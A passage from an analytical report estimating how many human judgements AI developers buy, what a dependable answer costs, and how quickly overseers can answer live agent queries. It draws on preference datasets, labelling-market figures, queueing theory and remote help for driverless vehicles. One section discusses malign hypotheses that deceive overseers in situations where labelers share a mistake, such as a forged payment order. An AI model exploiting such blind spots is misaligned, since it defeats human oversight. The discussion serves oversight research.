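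Other labels come from models. Liu and colleagues describe UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, as large-scale feedback generated by AI. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness according to a set of written principles. The training data contained 135,296 human comparisons and 182,831 from the model, so the model produced 57% of the roughly 318,000 comparisons. Such labels may reduce the need for human answers, but they aren't evidence that people could answer more questions.

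### From quick comparisons to expert tasks

Researchers still use human comparisons, though much of the public data is old. In 2026, Banerjee and colleagues trained models on four datasets that they class as human. Three date from 2022 or earlier. The fourth, HelpSteer3, is a human-labeled dataset from 2025, and they used up to 10,000 of its examples. Ashrafi and colleagues also used Anthropic's 2022 data and the Stanford dataset. PRISM, a 2024 dataset that Liu and colleagues discuss, was designed to capture how preferences differ between people and drew on 1,500 participants in 75 countries.

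These datasets are weak evidence of how many judgements the developers of today's leading models have bought. Kilcher and colleagues wrote in 2023 that human feedback data often remains private. Meta's figure of 1.4 million is more than three years old, and a current developer may have bought many more labels, or fewer that each took much longer to produce.

The amount of material in each comparison had already grown by 2023. Christiano and colleagues' contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long. Meta measured text in tokens, or pieces of words, and reported an average of 252 per example in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 799 in its own, where examples averaged almost four turns of dialogue. Meta's examples take far more reading to judge, but each comparison still adds one to the count.

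Training on tasks with checkable answers changes the human contribution more fundamentally. Liu and colleagues explain that a program can score answers to many mathematics and coding problems, so nobody has to compare them. In an early example, Lightman and colleagues trained one reward model on step labels and another only on whether each solution reached the right final answer. A program supplied almost all of the labels for the second model, and its training set was about ten times larger than PRM800K.

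Someone still has to write the problems and decide what counts as success. Developers now pay specialists for work such as writing scoring rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer) and building training environments (simulated settings where a model can attempt a task and a program can check the result).

Suppose a developer pays a lawyer to write one difficult question and a rubric with 20 criteria, which might take the lawyer a whole day. A model produces 500 answers, and a second model checks every answer against every criterion, giving 10,000 verdicts. Someone counting the judgements could report 10,000, 20, or one. Similarly, a programmer might build a copy of an online shop with a fault in its payment system, and write tests that show whether the fault is gone. A model could then attempt the repair thousands of times without asking the programmer anything.

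With work like this, a developer could spend more on human expertise each year while collecting fewer separate human judgements. The older totals are also a weaker precedent for expert oversight than they seem. Meta obtained more than a million choices between chatbot replies, but that is not evidence that anyone could obtain a million careful reviews of legal advice or software changes, which take longer and which fewer people are qualified to do.

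Quick comparisons are still useful, however. Liu and colleagues point out that automatic checks usually measure a narrow kind of quality and don't directly capture helpfulness, safety or tone. They expect human feedback to remain necessary where the right answer is subjective or depends on context. Many oversight queries would be like this, such as whether a customer would mind a particular change to an order.

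### The range in powers of ten

The demonstration sets for InstructGPT and Llama 2 each contain on the order of 10⁴ examples. Most of the other collections contain between about 4 × 10⁴ and 2 × 10⁵ judgements, counting each ranking and each reviewed solution as one. OpenAssistant's volunteers completed about 6 × 10⁵ tasks, and Meta's labelers made about 1.4 × 10⁶ comparisons.

The counting rule can change the figure for a single dataset by a factor of ten or more, but it changes the total much less. All the projects in the first table add up to about 2.5 million judgements if we count separate occasions, and at most about 4.3 million if we count every pair and every step. Either way the total is on the order of 10⁶, and a developer that had bought ten times as many judgements as Meta would have reached about 10⁷.

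## What does one dependable human answer cost?

Developers rarely publish what they pay for human judgements, so most known prices come from a few disclosures, job advertisements and leaked accounts. These sources give the price of an answer, but an overseer's answer also has to be right. An answer is dependable if the buyer has brought its chance of error below a stated level, either by collecting several labels for the same question or by paying an expert.

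### The price of one label

For their comparison of human and machine-made data, Banerjee and colleagues took a price from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke language models into harmful behaviour. The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000. The paper reports about 39,000 samples, and the public version of the dataset has about 45,000, which gives two possible prices:

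$60,000 / 39,000 ≈ $1.54 per sample

$60,000 / 45,000 ≈ $1.33 per sample

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that commissioning similar data today would cost roughly $1.30 to $1.55 per dependable answer, and they use $1.30 in their main calculations. This estimate isn't what anyone paid for the other datasets in their study.

The estimate covers only the workers' pay. A developer also has to find the workers, write their instructions, build the software they use and check what they produce. The $60,000 was a minimum, so the price per sample could be higher even without these costs.

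The samples also take more effort than picking the better of two finished replies, because a worker who is trying to provoke a model has to think of an approach and write messages. Banerjee and colleagues also apply the same $1.30 to Anthropic's data, where the average example has 180 tokens by their count, and to HelpSteer3, where it has 1,052. They reached the same conclusions with prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but an oversight query with ten pages of background would cost well above that range.

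Some of the paid work was careless. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused a template asking for an insulting term for a given target, starting with a given letter. A worker could produce many samples with little thought by changing the target each time. Workers on Mechanical Turk earn more by finishing more tasks per hour, so they have a reason to take shortcuts. If a tenth of the samples were useless, the price of a usable one would rise from $1.30 to about $1.44, and the buyer would also have to pay someone to find the bad ones.

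### What experts charge

A crowdworker can say which of two replies is more polite, but may not know whether a contract clause is enforceable. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI systems. The advertised hourly rates were $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

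These rates come from the upper end of a very uneven market. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the public job boards of companies that hire for this work, found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For US residents in law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate was $300 at Surge AI, a large supplier of training data, and $24 at Volga Partners. In a typical kind of work, the best-paying company advertised over four times as much as the worst-paying one. Some of this gap probably reflects different work, since job titles and duties vary, but a buyer can't look up a standard price for a lawyer's judgement.

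Average pay is lower than the headline rates. *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* gives an average of $95 an hour for the contractors of Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training material. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article in The Verge, gives a rate of around $30 an hour for Surge's labelling platform. The table shows what a five-minute answer would cost at each rate, and how much time the $1.30 label price would buy.

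| Who answers | Pay per hour | Pay for five minutes | Time that $1.30 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker on Surge's platform | about $30 | $2.50 | 2 minutes 36 seconds |
| Average Mercor contractor | $95 | $7.92 | 49 seconds |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | $10.00 | 39 seconds |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | $14.17 | 28 seconds |
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | $33.33 | 12 seconds |

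*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, Zhidongxi, 2026) reports that Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue on to contractors. Its customers therefore pay roughly one and a half times the contractors' wages, or about $140 for an hour of work at the average rate. An attorney who earns $400 an hour would cost them around $600.

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang assume that a piece of expert work costs $100, though nobody has stated how long each piece takes. Mercor pays its average contractor about that much per hour, so $100 is a reasonable guess for an hour-long task. They apply this price to two models whose developers disclosed how much data and computing they used. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, was trained on about 140,000 samples with about $500,000 of computing. At $100 each, the samples would have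 cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, was trained on 600 samples with $360 of computing. Its samples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much.

The $100 is an assumption in both cases, and Zhu and Kang point out that the MiniMax figure applies only if humans labelled the data, since another model could have produced it. They also note that human data would still cost more than computing even if their price were ten times too high. For oversight, the useful part of the estimate is that an hour of expert work, at $100, costs about 77 times as much as a quick comparison, at $1.30.

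### How much developers spend

Leaked accounts give some idea of the market's size. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of this, roughly $560 million, came from developers of large AI models. If two thirds of the total revenue went to contractors, they earned around $410 million in six months.

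Mercor's business was still growing quickly at the end of that period. In June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, according to 茄子. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is close to two thirds of the June revenue rate, and about $133 per contractor per day. If the average hourly rate is still near $95, contractors average less than an hour and a half of paid work a day.

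| Company | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | over $1 billion | 2024 |
| Scale AI | about $870 million | 2024 |
| Mercor | $614 million | first half of 2026 |
| Handshake, AI training only | nearly $1 billion a year | annual rate during 2026 |

The figures for Surge and Scale come from *Feeding the machine*, and the figure for Handshake comes from The Information. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. Its annual rate had been $550 million in January, up from no more than $10 million a year earlier.

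How much a single laboratory spends is less certain. Perrigo (2025), in *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*, quotes an estimate of around $1 billion a year for each of the leading AI companies. The estimate comes from Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Handshake, who sells this kind of data and benefits if demand looks strong. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives an OpenAI forecast of $500 million for one year's training data and less in later years. The article doesn't define what that figure covers, so it could include licences for existing text or exclude some payments to labelers.

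*Feeding the machine* has the highest estimate. Investors and industry insiders told its reporters that laboratories would spend over $10 billion in 2025, with the vast majority coming from about five companies, or almost $2 billion each. The article says there are no good statistics, and the suppliers' own numbers don't reach that total. Scale expected $2 billion in 2025 and Mercor's revenue was about $360 million. If Surge only matched its 2024 revenue, the three together would account for about a third of $10 billion. Many smaller suppliers exist, but to make up the rest they would have had to sell nearly twice as much as the three combined. A range of $500 million to $2 billion a year for a leading laboratory covers all of these estimates, and $1 billion is a fair middle value.

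Human data is a large expense even by the standards of AI development. Zhu and Kang estimate that in 2024 the main labelling companies' revenue was about 3.1 times the cost of the computing used to train that year's leading models. This ratio somewhat overstates spending on human data relative to computing, because it counts everything the labelling companies sold but only the final training run of each released model. It leaves out the cost of failed runs, experiments and building data centres.

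Much of this money pays for problems, simulated software and grading rubrics rather than judgements. People who write rubrics told The Verge that a single one can easily take ten hours or more. For example, one question in OpenAI's published medical test is about an unresponsive neighbour. A model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and the rubric has 16 other criteria.

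At $95 an hour, a rubric that takes ten hours to write costs $950 in wages, or about $1,400 with Mercor's share. Industry insiders say laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At that price, 100,000 rubrics would cost about $140 million and include no judgements of particular model outputs. Developers' spending shows how much they will pay for human expertise, but dividing it by $1.30 per judgement would greatly overstate how many judgements they bought.

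### How often people agree

Competent people often disagree about preference labels, which makes a single overseer's answer harder to trust.

| Judgements | How often two people agreed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 63% |
| InstructGPT, labelers who supplied training data | about 73% |
| InstructGPT, a separate group of labelers | about 77% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | 80% |
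| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | 60% |

With two options, people flipping coins would agree half the time, so 63% is not far above chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance agreement, is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In Banerjee and colleagues' own check, kappa was 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.21 for summaries.

For that check, two of the paper's authors each judged the same 50 pairs of answers for helpfulness and 50 pairs of summaries. With so few cases, the 80% is compatible with true agreement from about 67% to 89%, and the 60% with about 46% to 72%. The result for summaries could therefore be due to chance. Both authors had helped to design the study and worked from the same instructions, so one might expect them to agree more often than strangers would.

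Agreement can be low even when nobody has made a mistake. Two summaries may be equally good, or one reader may prefer short summaries and another detailed ones. Developers also tend to collect labels on pairs of answers from similar models, so the answers may differ only slightly. Overseers might agree much more often about whether an agent should delete a customer's only backup. But an asking learner is supposed to ask about cases that its data has not settled, and some of those will be hard for people too.

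Agreement also differs from accuracy. Two people who both misread a document agree perfectly and are both wrong. To get from one to the other, one has to assume that every question has a right answer, that all labelers are equally accurate, and that their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's error makes another's no more likely. If each is right with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

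agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Labelers who are right 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of questions, almost exactly the figure for Anthropic's data. Agreement of 73%, as for InstructGPT, would imply an accuracy of about 84%, and agreement of 80% would imply about 89%. An accuracy of 75% is therefore a reasonable working assumption for cheap labels, though nobody has measured it. If labelers share their mistakes, the formula gives the wrong accuracy, and the error can't be detected from agreement rates alone.

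### The price of a dependable answer

Suppose a buyer wants the right answer to a yes-or-no question at least 99% of the time. A single label with 75% accuracy falls far short of this, but the buyer can ask several people and go with the majority. With three labelers, the majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.156

The chance of error falls from 25% to about 16%, at three times the price. The results for larger groups, calculated the same way, are below.

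| Labelers | Chance that the majority is wrong | Cost at $1.30 per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $1.30 |
| 3 | 15.6% | $3.90 |
| 5 | 10.4% | $6.50 |
| 9 | 4.9% | $11.70 |
| 17 | 1.2% | $22.10 |
| 19 | 0.9% | $24.70 |
| 33 | 0.1% | $42.90 |

It takes 19 labelers to bring the error below 1%, so a dependable answer costs about $25, or about $29 at $1.55 per label, the upper end of Banerjee and colleagues' range. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% takes only 14 more labelers, since each extra pair of votes removes more than a quarter of the remaining error.

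The price depends heavily on how accurate the labelers are to begin with.

| Accuracy of each labeler | Agreement this would produce | Labelers needed for an error below 1% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | about 130 | about $170 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 19 | $24.70 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 9 | $11.70 |
| 90% | 82% | 5 | $6.50 |

Better labelers are therefore worth much more per answer. A buyer who needs nine people at 85% accuracy could pay each of them $2.70 and still spend slightly less than on 19 people at 75%. This fits the move towards better-paid contractors, although developers also have other reasons for it.

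A buyer can get the same reliability for less money by collecting votes one at a time and stopping when one answer is five votes ahead. If labelers are 75% accurate, each vote triples the odds of the answer it supports. A lead of five therefore gives odds of 243 to 1, provided that both answers were equally likely at the start. This takes about ten votes on average and costs about $13. It is slower, because each labeler has to finish before the buyer knows whether to ask another. If an agent is waiting, it may be better to pay 19 people to answer at the same time.

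The alternative is to pay an expert. At Mercor's average rate, $25 buys about 16 minutes of a contractor's time, or ten if the buyer also pays Mercor's share. If the contractor is a specialist who is right 99% of the time, those minutes could be a better purchase than 19 opinions from people who don't know the field. But high pay doesn't guarantee that accuracy. *Feeding the machine* describes models trained with experts' ratings that only sound more expert and are still too unreliable to use. This suggests that experts, too, can rate an answer highly because of how it sounds.

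If each expert were right 95% of the time, a majority of three would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases. Three software engineers would earn $30 in total for a five-minute question, and the buyer would pay about $45. Three attorneys at $400 an hour would earn $100 and cost the buyer about $150. If each engineer spent an hour on the question, the three would cost about $540. The $25 price therefore applies to short questions that ordinary labelers can understand.

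### Mistakes that labelers share

The calculation with 19 labelers depends on their mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that four questions in five are straightforward, and each labeler gets 90% of those right. The remaining fifth are misleading, and each labeler gets only 15% of them right. Average accuracy is still 75%:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 15% = 75%

The majority of 19 votes is almost always right on the straightforward questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones. The overall error is therefore about 20%, compared with 25% for a single label. The buyer has spent $25 instead of $1.30 to reduce the error by five percentage points, and a thousand more labelers wouldn't reduce it further.

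The agreement rate doesn't show whether labelers share the same mistakes. In this example, two labelers agree on about 80% of questions, the rate Banerjee and colleagues found for helpfulness. If their mistakes were independent, that rate would imply 89% accuracy, and about seven votes would make the answer dependable, but with the shared mistakes in this example, no number of votes would be enough. To tell the two cases apart, the buyer needs some questions with known answers, and those questions have to be misleading in the same ways as the real ones.

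Labelers will probably make some of the same mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research showing that assertiveness and style sway people who judge text. If a confident but false explanation persuades one labeler, it will probably persuade others. Labelers from the same marketplace may have the same incentive to hurry, and people without medical training all lack the knowledge to spot bad medical advice. In oversight, labelers would also usually see the same description of the situation, so if the system leaves out an important fact, all 19 will answer without it.

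In an extreme example, Banerjee and colleagues had a language model judge each pair of answers 32 times for part of their study and took the majority verdict. On helpfulness, about 92% of the votes matched the majority on average. As they point out, this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts match human preferences. If the model is biased toward long answers, that bias will affect most of the 32 votes.

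### What a wrong answer does to the guarantees

An ordinary training run can succeed despite many wrong labels, because the reward model learns from thousands of labels and occasional mistakes tend to cancel out. A wrong answer can do much more harm to some algorithms that learn by asking questions. If an answer is wrong, Kosoy's algorithm drops the true hypothesis and has no way to restore it.

With a weight ratio of 1,000, this algorithm needs up to about 1,010 queries. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, about ten will be wrong on average, and the chance that all are right is only about 1 in 25,000. For a 99% chance of no mistakes, the error rate per answer must be about one in 100,000. If mistakes are independent, 63 labelers are enough to reach that rate, at a cost of about $82. But if one question in a thousand misleads most labelers, there is a 64% chance that the 1,010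 include at least one such question, however many votes the buyer pays for.

The learner that Cohen and colleagues designed can tolerate an occasional human mistake, because an unexpected answer lowers the weight of the true hypothesis without necessarily removing it. But if the human would reliably approve a harmful action, the true hypothesis predicts approval, and a malign one might too. If both do, the learner may act without asking. The theorem still holds in this case, because it guarantees that the system will behave much as the human would have.

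An average error rate may also mislead when some hypotheses are malign. Researchers measure agreement on ordinary comparisons, which nobody selected to deceive the labelers. A malign hypothesis would be most effective if it deceived overseers only in situations where they are all likely to make the same mistake. People who are right 99.9% of the time on ordinary questions could be wrong almost every time in those few situations.

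In the invoice example, the owner stopped the malign hypothesis by refusing to send the firm's bank balance to a stranger. Suppose the stranger had attached a convincing forged order, and 19 labelers had to decide in the owner's place. They would all see the same forgery, and most would approve the payment. Someone would have to check the order another way, such as by calling the supplier on a number from the firm's own records. The $25 that pays for 19 labels would buy about ten minutes of one person's time for this, at the average price Mercor charges its customers.

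## How long does an answer take, and what does an immediate one cost?

A dependable answer to a short question costs about $25, as long as it doesn't matter when the answer arrives. Some oversight queries are deferred, meaning they can wait hours or days. For example, an agent sorting a company's old files can set the doubtful ones aside and carry on with the rest. A live query holds up the agent until somebody answers, as when an agent moving a firm's email to a new server asks whether it may switch off the old one.

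The record of training data is a good guide to how long deferred queries would take. For live queries, businesses and experiments that pay people to be ready to answer are better evidence.

### Time spent judging

Simple comparisons take seconds. For one Atari game, Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons between short clips in at most five hours, or about three seconds each. Comparing text takes longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators chose between pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's 2022 data, with "neutral" as a third option, and took a little under a minute per choice on average. They then watched a replay of their work and explained their choices aloud, which took about five more minutes per choice. An overseer who has to give reasons may therefore need six times as long as one who only chooses.

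The time per label is a poor guide to how long a project lasts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, gives a range of ten seconds to five minutes for each preference label. The estimated cost per label was $0.10 to $0.70, well below the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues assume. Yet the labelling took fewer than 20 people about nine months, and they fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. At one minute a pair, 20 people working full time could have finished in under three months. Either the average pair took much longer than a minute, or the labellers spent much of the nine months on something else.

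Expert tasks take hours. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about people who produce training data for companies such as Mercor, describes a retail specialist who wrote requests that a model would fail. Her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, at which point she switched off her time-tracking software and asked chatbots to help. Another worker read his instructions with the timer off to look faster. Recorded times for expert work may therefore be too short, and a tight deadline can produce an answer that isn't really a human's.

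### Weekly batches

Before any judging starts, a developer has to find a supplier, agree a contract and write instructions. According to Lambert, the labels then arrive in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and developers have to book work on mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A second group of workers reviews finished expert tasks.

The weekly schedule suits the way developers train models, because a model's answers change as it improves and comparisons between its old answers become less useful. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic collected comparisons on its latest models, retrained on them, and gave the new models to its crowdworkers, in a cycle of about a week. Meta also collected its comparisons for *Llama 2* weekly, in 14 batches averaging about 101,000 comparisons each. Meta's labelers got faster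 with practice, but the choices became harder because the models were improving.

A labeler on one of these projects might spend a minute on a judgement that the developer first uses several days later. The delay does the developer almost no harm. It also lets the supplier keep its labelers busy, because there are always unjudged pairs waiting and they can be judged in any order.

### What an agent has to wait for

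People who answer live queries can sign contracts, read instructions and train before a query arrives. The agent still has to wait for someone to become free, read about the situation and decide. If the answer has to be dependable, the agent may also have to wait for other people to vote or for an expert to check the answer.

An overseer could easily spend longer reading than deciding. A labeler comparing two replies can see the whole case on one screen, but an agent may have worked for hours before it asks a question, and its overseer has to find out what it has done. The examples below assume three minutes per answer, which is optimistic for complicated work. That allows about one minute to decide, as in He and colleagues' study, and two to read a summary of roughly 500 words.

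Somebody also has to be available when the query arrives. Data companies already get some of this availability free. The workers 凤凰网 describes were not paid to wait, but they dropped whatever they were doing when a manager announced new tasks, and one was told for five weeks that a project was about to start. Unpaid waiting is a poor basis for live oversight because the company can't know who will turn up, so a reliable service would have to pay people to wait.

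### How many people have to be on duty

Telephone companies faced the same problem when deciding how many operators to employ. The standard solution is a formula called Erlang C, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that answers take varying amounts of time, that anyone on duty can take any request, and that requests join a line when everyone is busy. The formula gives the share of requests that have to wait, based on the number of people on duty and the amount of work.

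Suppose a system makes ten live queries an hour and each takes three minutes to answer. That is 30 minutes of work per hour, or half of one person's time. With one person on duty, half the queries would have to wait because that person was already answering another. With two people, 10% would have to wait, and with three, 1.5%. If at most 5% of queries may wait, the operator needs three people, who will be idle five-sixths of the time.

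A thousand queries an hour would keep 50 people fully busy. With 63 people on duty, 5.1% of queries have to wait, which is close enough to the target. A 64th person would reduce that to 3.7%. The table adds a case in between and shows what each answer costs if people earn $30 an hour.

| Queries an hour | Work, in full-time people | People on duty | Queries that wait for a free person | Share of paid time spent answering | Pay per answer |
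|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5% | 17% | $9.00 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 3.6% | 50% | $3.00 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 63 | 5.1% | 79% | $1.89 |

A deferred answer takes three minutes of work, which costs $1.50 at this rate. An immediate answer costs six times as much at ten queries an hour, but only about a quarter more at a thousand. The same ratios apply to experts, for whom Mercor's customers pay roughly $140 an hour on average. At that rate, a deferred answer would cost $7, and an immediate one would cost $42 at ten queries an hour and about $8.80 at a thousand.

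Large groups of waiting workers are more efficient because busy and quiet moments partly cancel out. *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (Bernstein, Karger and colleagues, 2012) shows that when several groups merge, the number of spare workers needs to grow only with the square root of the number of groups.

Specialisation, by contrast, raises the number of people needed. If the thousand queries divide evenly among ten fields, and a lawyer can't answer for a pharmacist, each field needs its own ten people. That makes 100 on duty instead of 63. With a hundred fields, each receiving ten queries an hour, the total would be 300.

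Longer answers also increase staffing more for large operations. If each answer takes six minutes, because the overseer has to explain it or read more, the smallest operation in the table needs four people instead of three, and the largest needs about 118 instead of 63.

Collecting votes is expensive when an agent is waiting, because all 19 labelers have to be free at the same time. With a deferred query, each can vote whenever they have a spare moment. At ten live queries an hour, the operator would need three panels of 19, or 57 people, to keep the share of queries that have to wait below 5%. At $30 an hour per person, each answer would cost $171, compared with $28.50 if the operator paid only for the time 19 labelers spend answering.

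These figures are probably too low for many real systems, because queries don't always arrive independently. If a thousand copies of one agent use the same website and its login page changes overnight, they could all ask about it within a few minutes. Bernstein and colleagues similarly note that tasks on Mechanical Turk arrive in larger surges than their model assumes.

### Cover at all hours

An office that opens for 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours. Driverless vehicle companies provide some evidence of how many employees it takes to staff one position around the clock. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, keeps remote staff available day and night. They work 12-hour shifts, three days one week and four the next. That averages 42 hours a week, so each position needs four people,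 with nobody left to cover breaks, holidays or illness.

May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its remote staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, as well as lunch. According to the company's letter to the same senator, this leaves six hours and 55 minutes of active work in a shift. If its staff worked five such shifts a week, keeping one seat filled at all times would take almost five people.

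Three seats therefore require 12 to 15 employees, and 63 seats require roughly 250 to 310. For the system that makes ten queries an hour, answering takes 84 hours of work a week, which two people could do in ordinary office hours if the queries could wait until morning.

Agents also lose time waiting for answers. At a thousand queries an hour and three minutes per answer, about 50 agents are idle at any moment, one for each person answering. Queuing for a free overseer adds very little to this. The few queries that have to queue wait about 14 seconds on average with 63 people on duty, and a little over a minute with three.

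The cost of waiting depends on what has stopped and how often the agent asks. If an agent runs on a computer that costs $10 an hour, a three-minute pause wastes 50 cents. If ten factory workers earning $30 an hour each must also wait, their idle time costs $15, more than the answer itself. An agent that pauses for three minutes after every ten minutes of work spends 23% of its time waiting. An agent that can switch to another task while it waits loses much less time, so designers have good reason to turn live queries into deferred ones where they can.

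### Crowd workers paid to stand by

*VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) was an early test of fast human answers. Its phone application let blind people photograph something and ask a question about it aloud, and workers on Mechanical Turk sent back answers. One user photographed an oven dial and asked what temperature it showed.

The system began recruiting workers as soon as someone started taking a picture, which gave it an average head start of about 78 seconds. It advertised up to 64 times as many tasks as it needed so that workers would notice them, and it kept early arrivals busy with old questions. Eleven blind people asked 82 questions. The first answer took 133 seconds on average and was correct 87% of the time, counting replies that accurately explained why the photo was unusable. Each question received an average of 3.3 answers, which cost seven cents in total. Workers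 took an average of 36 seconds to answer a question, so most of the delay came from finding someone who was free.

In a second test, Bigham and colleagues paid to keep about eight workers available for a whole day. Three users asked 15 questions, and a correct answer now took 27 seconds on average. The group cost $4.67 an hour, or about $112 for the day. That is nearly $7.50 per question, about a hundred times as much as in the first test. Almost all of the money paid for time when the workers had no questions to answer. They could have given 700 answers an hour, at less than one cent each.

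Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011), in *Crowds in Two Seconds*, cut the delay further by paying workers half a cent to one cent a minute to stay on call, while letting them do other jobs. A chime and a pop-up message called the workers back when a task was ready. If the wait was under ten minutes, roughly half returned within two seconds and about three-quarters within three. After longer waits, between a third and half never came back. A three-cent bonus for returning within two seconds largely solved this, raising the share who did so after waits of up to ten minutes from 25% to 61%.

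At half a cent a minute, one waiting worker costs 30 cents an hour, a hundredth of the $30 assumed above. The price was so low because the workers had no special training and could earn money elsewhere while they waited. They also had very little to read. Their tasks included clicking on the verbs in a paragraph and choosing the best frame from a ten-second video. In one application they voted on which of two pictures looked better, and the user received five votes in as little as five seconds.

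Bernstein and colleagues' 2012 analysis also relies on workers being easy to replace. When a worker leaves the waiting group to do a task, the system recruits another, which took about six seconds in earlier experiments. At that speed, three waiting workers are enough for five tasks a minute. A company that needs trained overseers has no such supply of replacements. Even on Mechanical Turk, the researchers could usually keep only 20 or 30 workers waiting at once.

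Their practice of calling workers back shortly before a task arrived would also work with trained staff. Half of the workers called back this way reacted within half a second of seeing the task. An agent could warn its overseers when it is approaching a doubtful step, so that somebody has already read the background when the question comes.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Remote employees at driverless-vehicle companies routinely answer live queries from the vehicles. When a vehicle encounters something unclear, such as an unusual road closure, it contacts an employee, who can confirm what the cameras show or suggest a path. The vehicle usually stays in control and can reject the suggestion.

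In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office, found that all seven refused to disclose how often employees help the vehicles. He then urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Outsiders cannot work out the price of an answer without knowing the number of requests. Waymo did, however, publish its staffing.

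Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote employees on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. The fleet was providing over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour, so each ride had less than two minutes of an employee's time. That includes idle time and the work of a senior team that deals with collisions, the police and towing.

Waymo's letter to Markey puts the average time between a request and the employee's advice at "a matter of seconds", including the time the employee takes to look and reply. If each request occupied someone for 30 seconds, the Erlang C queueing formula implies that 70 people could handle about 6,700 requests an hour, or nearly three per ride, with 5% of requests having to wait. The real limit would be lower, because some incidents take much longer and employees may answer only the types of request they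 are certified for. At $30 an hour each, the 70 people would cost less than 90 cents per ride. Waymo probably pays less than that, since about half of them work in the Philippines.

These figures show that a company can afford standby staff for a large fleet, but Waymo's queries are unusually easy to handle. The employee sees a street, which most people can take in at a glance. Someone asked about a day's worth of changes to a company's software would need much longer. The cars also keep making decisions while they wait, and Waymo says they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. An asking learner couldn't do the same, because its safety guarantee requires it to wait for the human whenever it asks.

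Training people to answer this quickly also takes time. Motional's reply to the senator describes a programme of about 60 days. The questions change as the technology improves: unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of the requests from Motional's cars in 2022, but only about 6% by March 2026.

Trained employees still make mistakes. Senator Markey's office describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote employee gave the car wrong information. The companies had all assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

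If nobody answers, the vehicle needs something safe to do. Aurora's trucks can pull off the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are, and says in its letter that when they are stretched it could bring in more people, pass requests to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available to customers. The developer of a software agent could likewise stop accepting new tasks whenever its overseers were busy. It would then need fewer spare overseers but would lose some business at the busiest times.

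## What happens when an agent's own user has to answer?

Driverless-car companies keep staff on standby to answer questions from their vehicles. A coding agent, which writes and runs software, can usually ask only the user who gave it the task. When it needs permission or information, it stops and asks that user, who may be busy with something else.

In a permission prompt, the agent asks whether it may take an action, such as running a command or contacting a website. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the session. In a clarifying question, the agent asks for a fact or a choice, such as which customers a vague instruction referred to. Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs through the screen, make similar requests. Codex's requests to control an app go to the user even if a model reviews its other actions,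 according to OpenAI's documentation.

Answering an agent's questions takes its user's attention. The company that sells the agent pays nothing for the answers, and an employer pays for them only through the user's salary, so they don't appear in any labeling budget.

### How often agents ask

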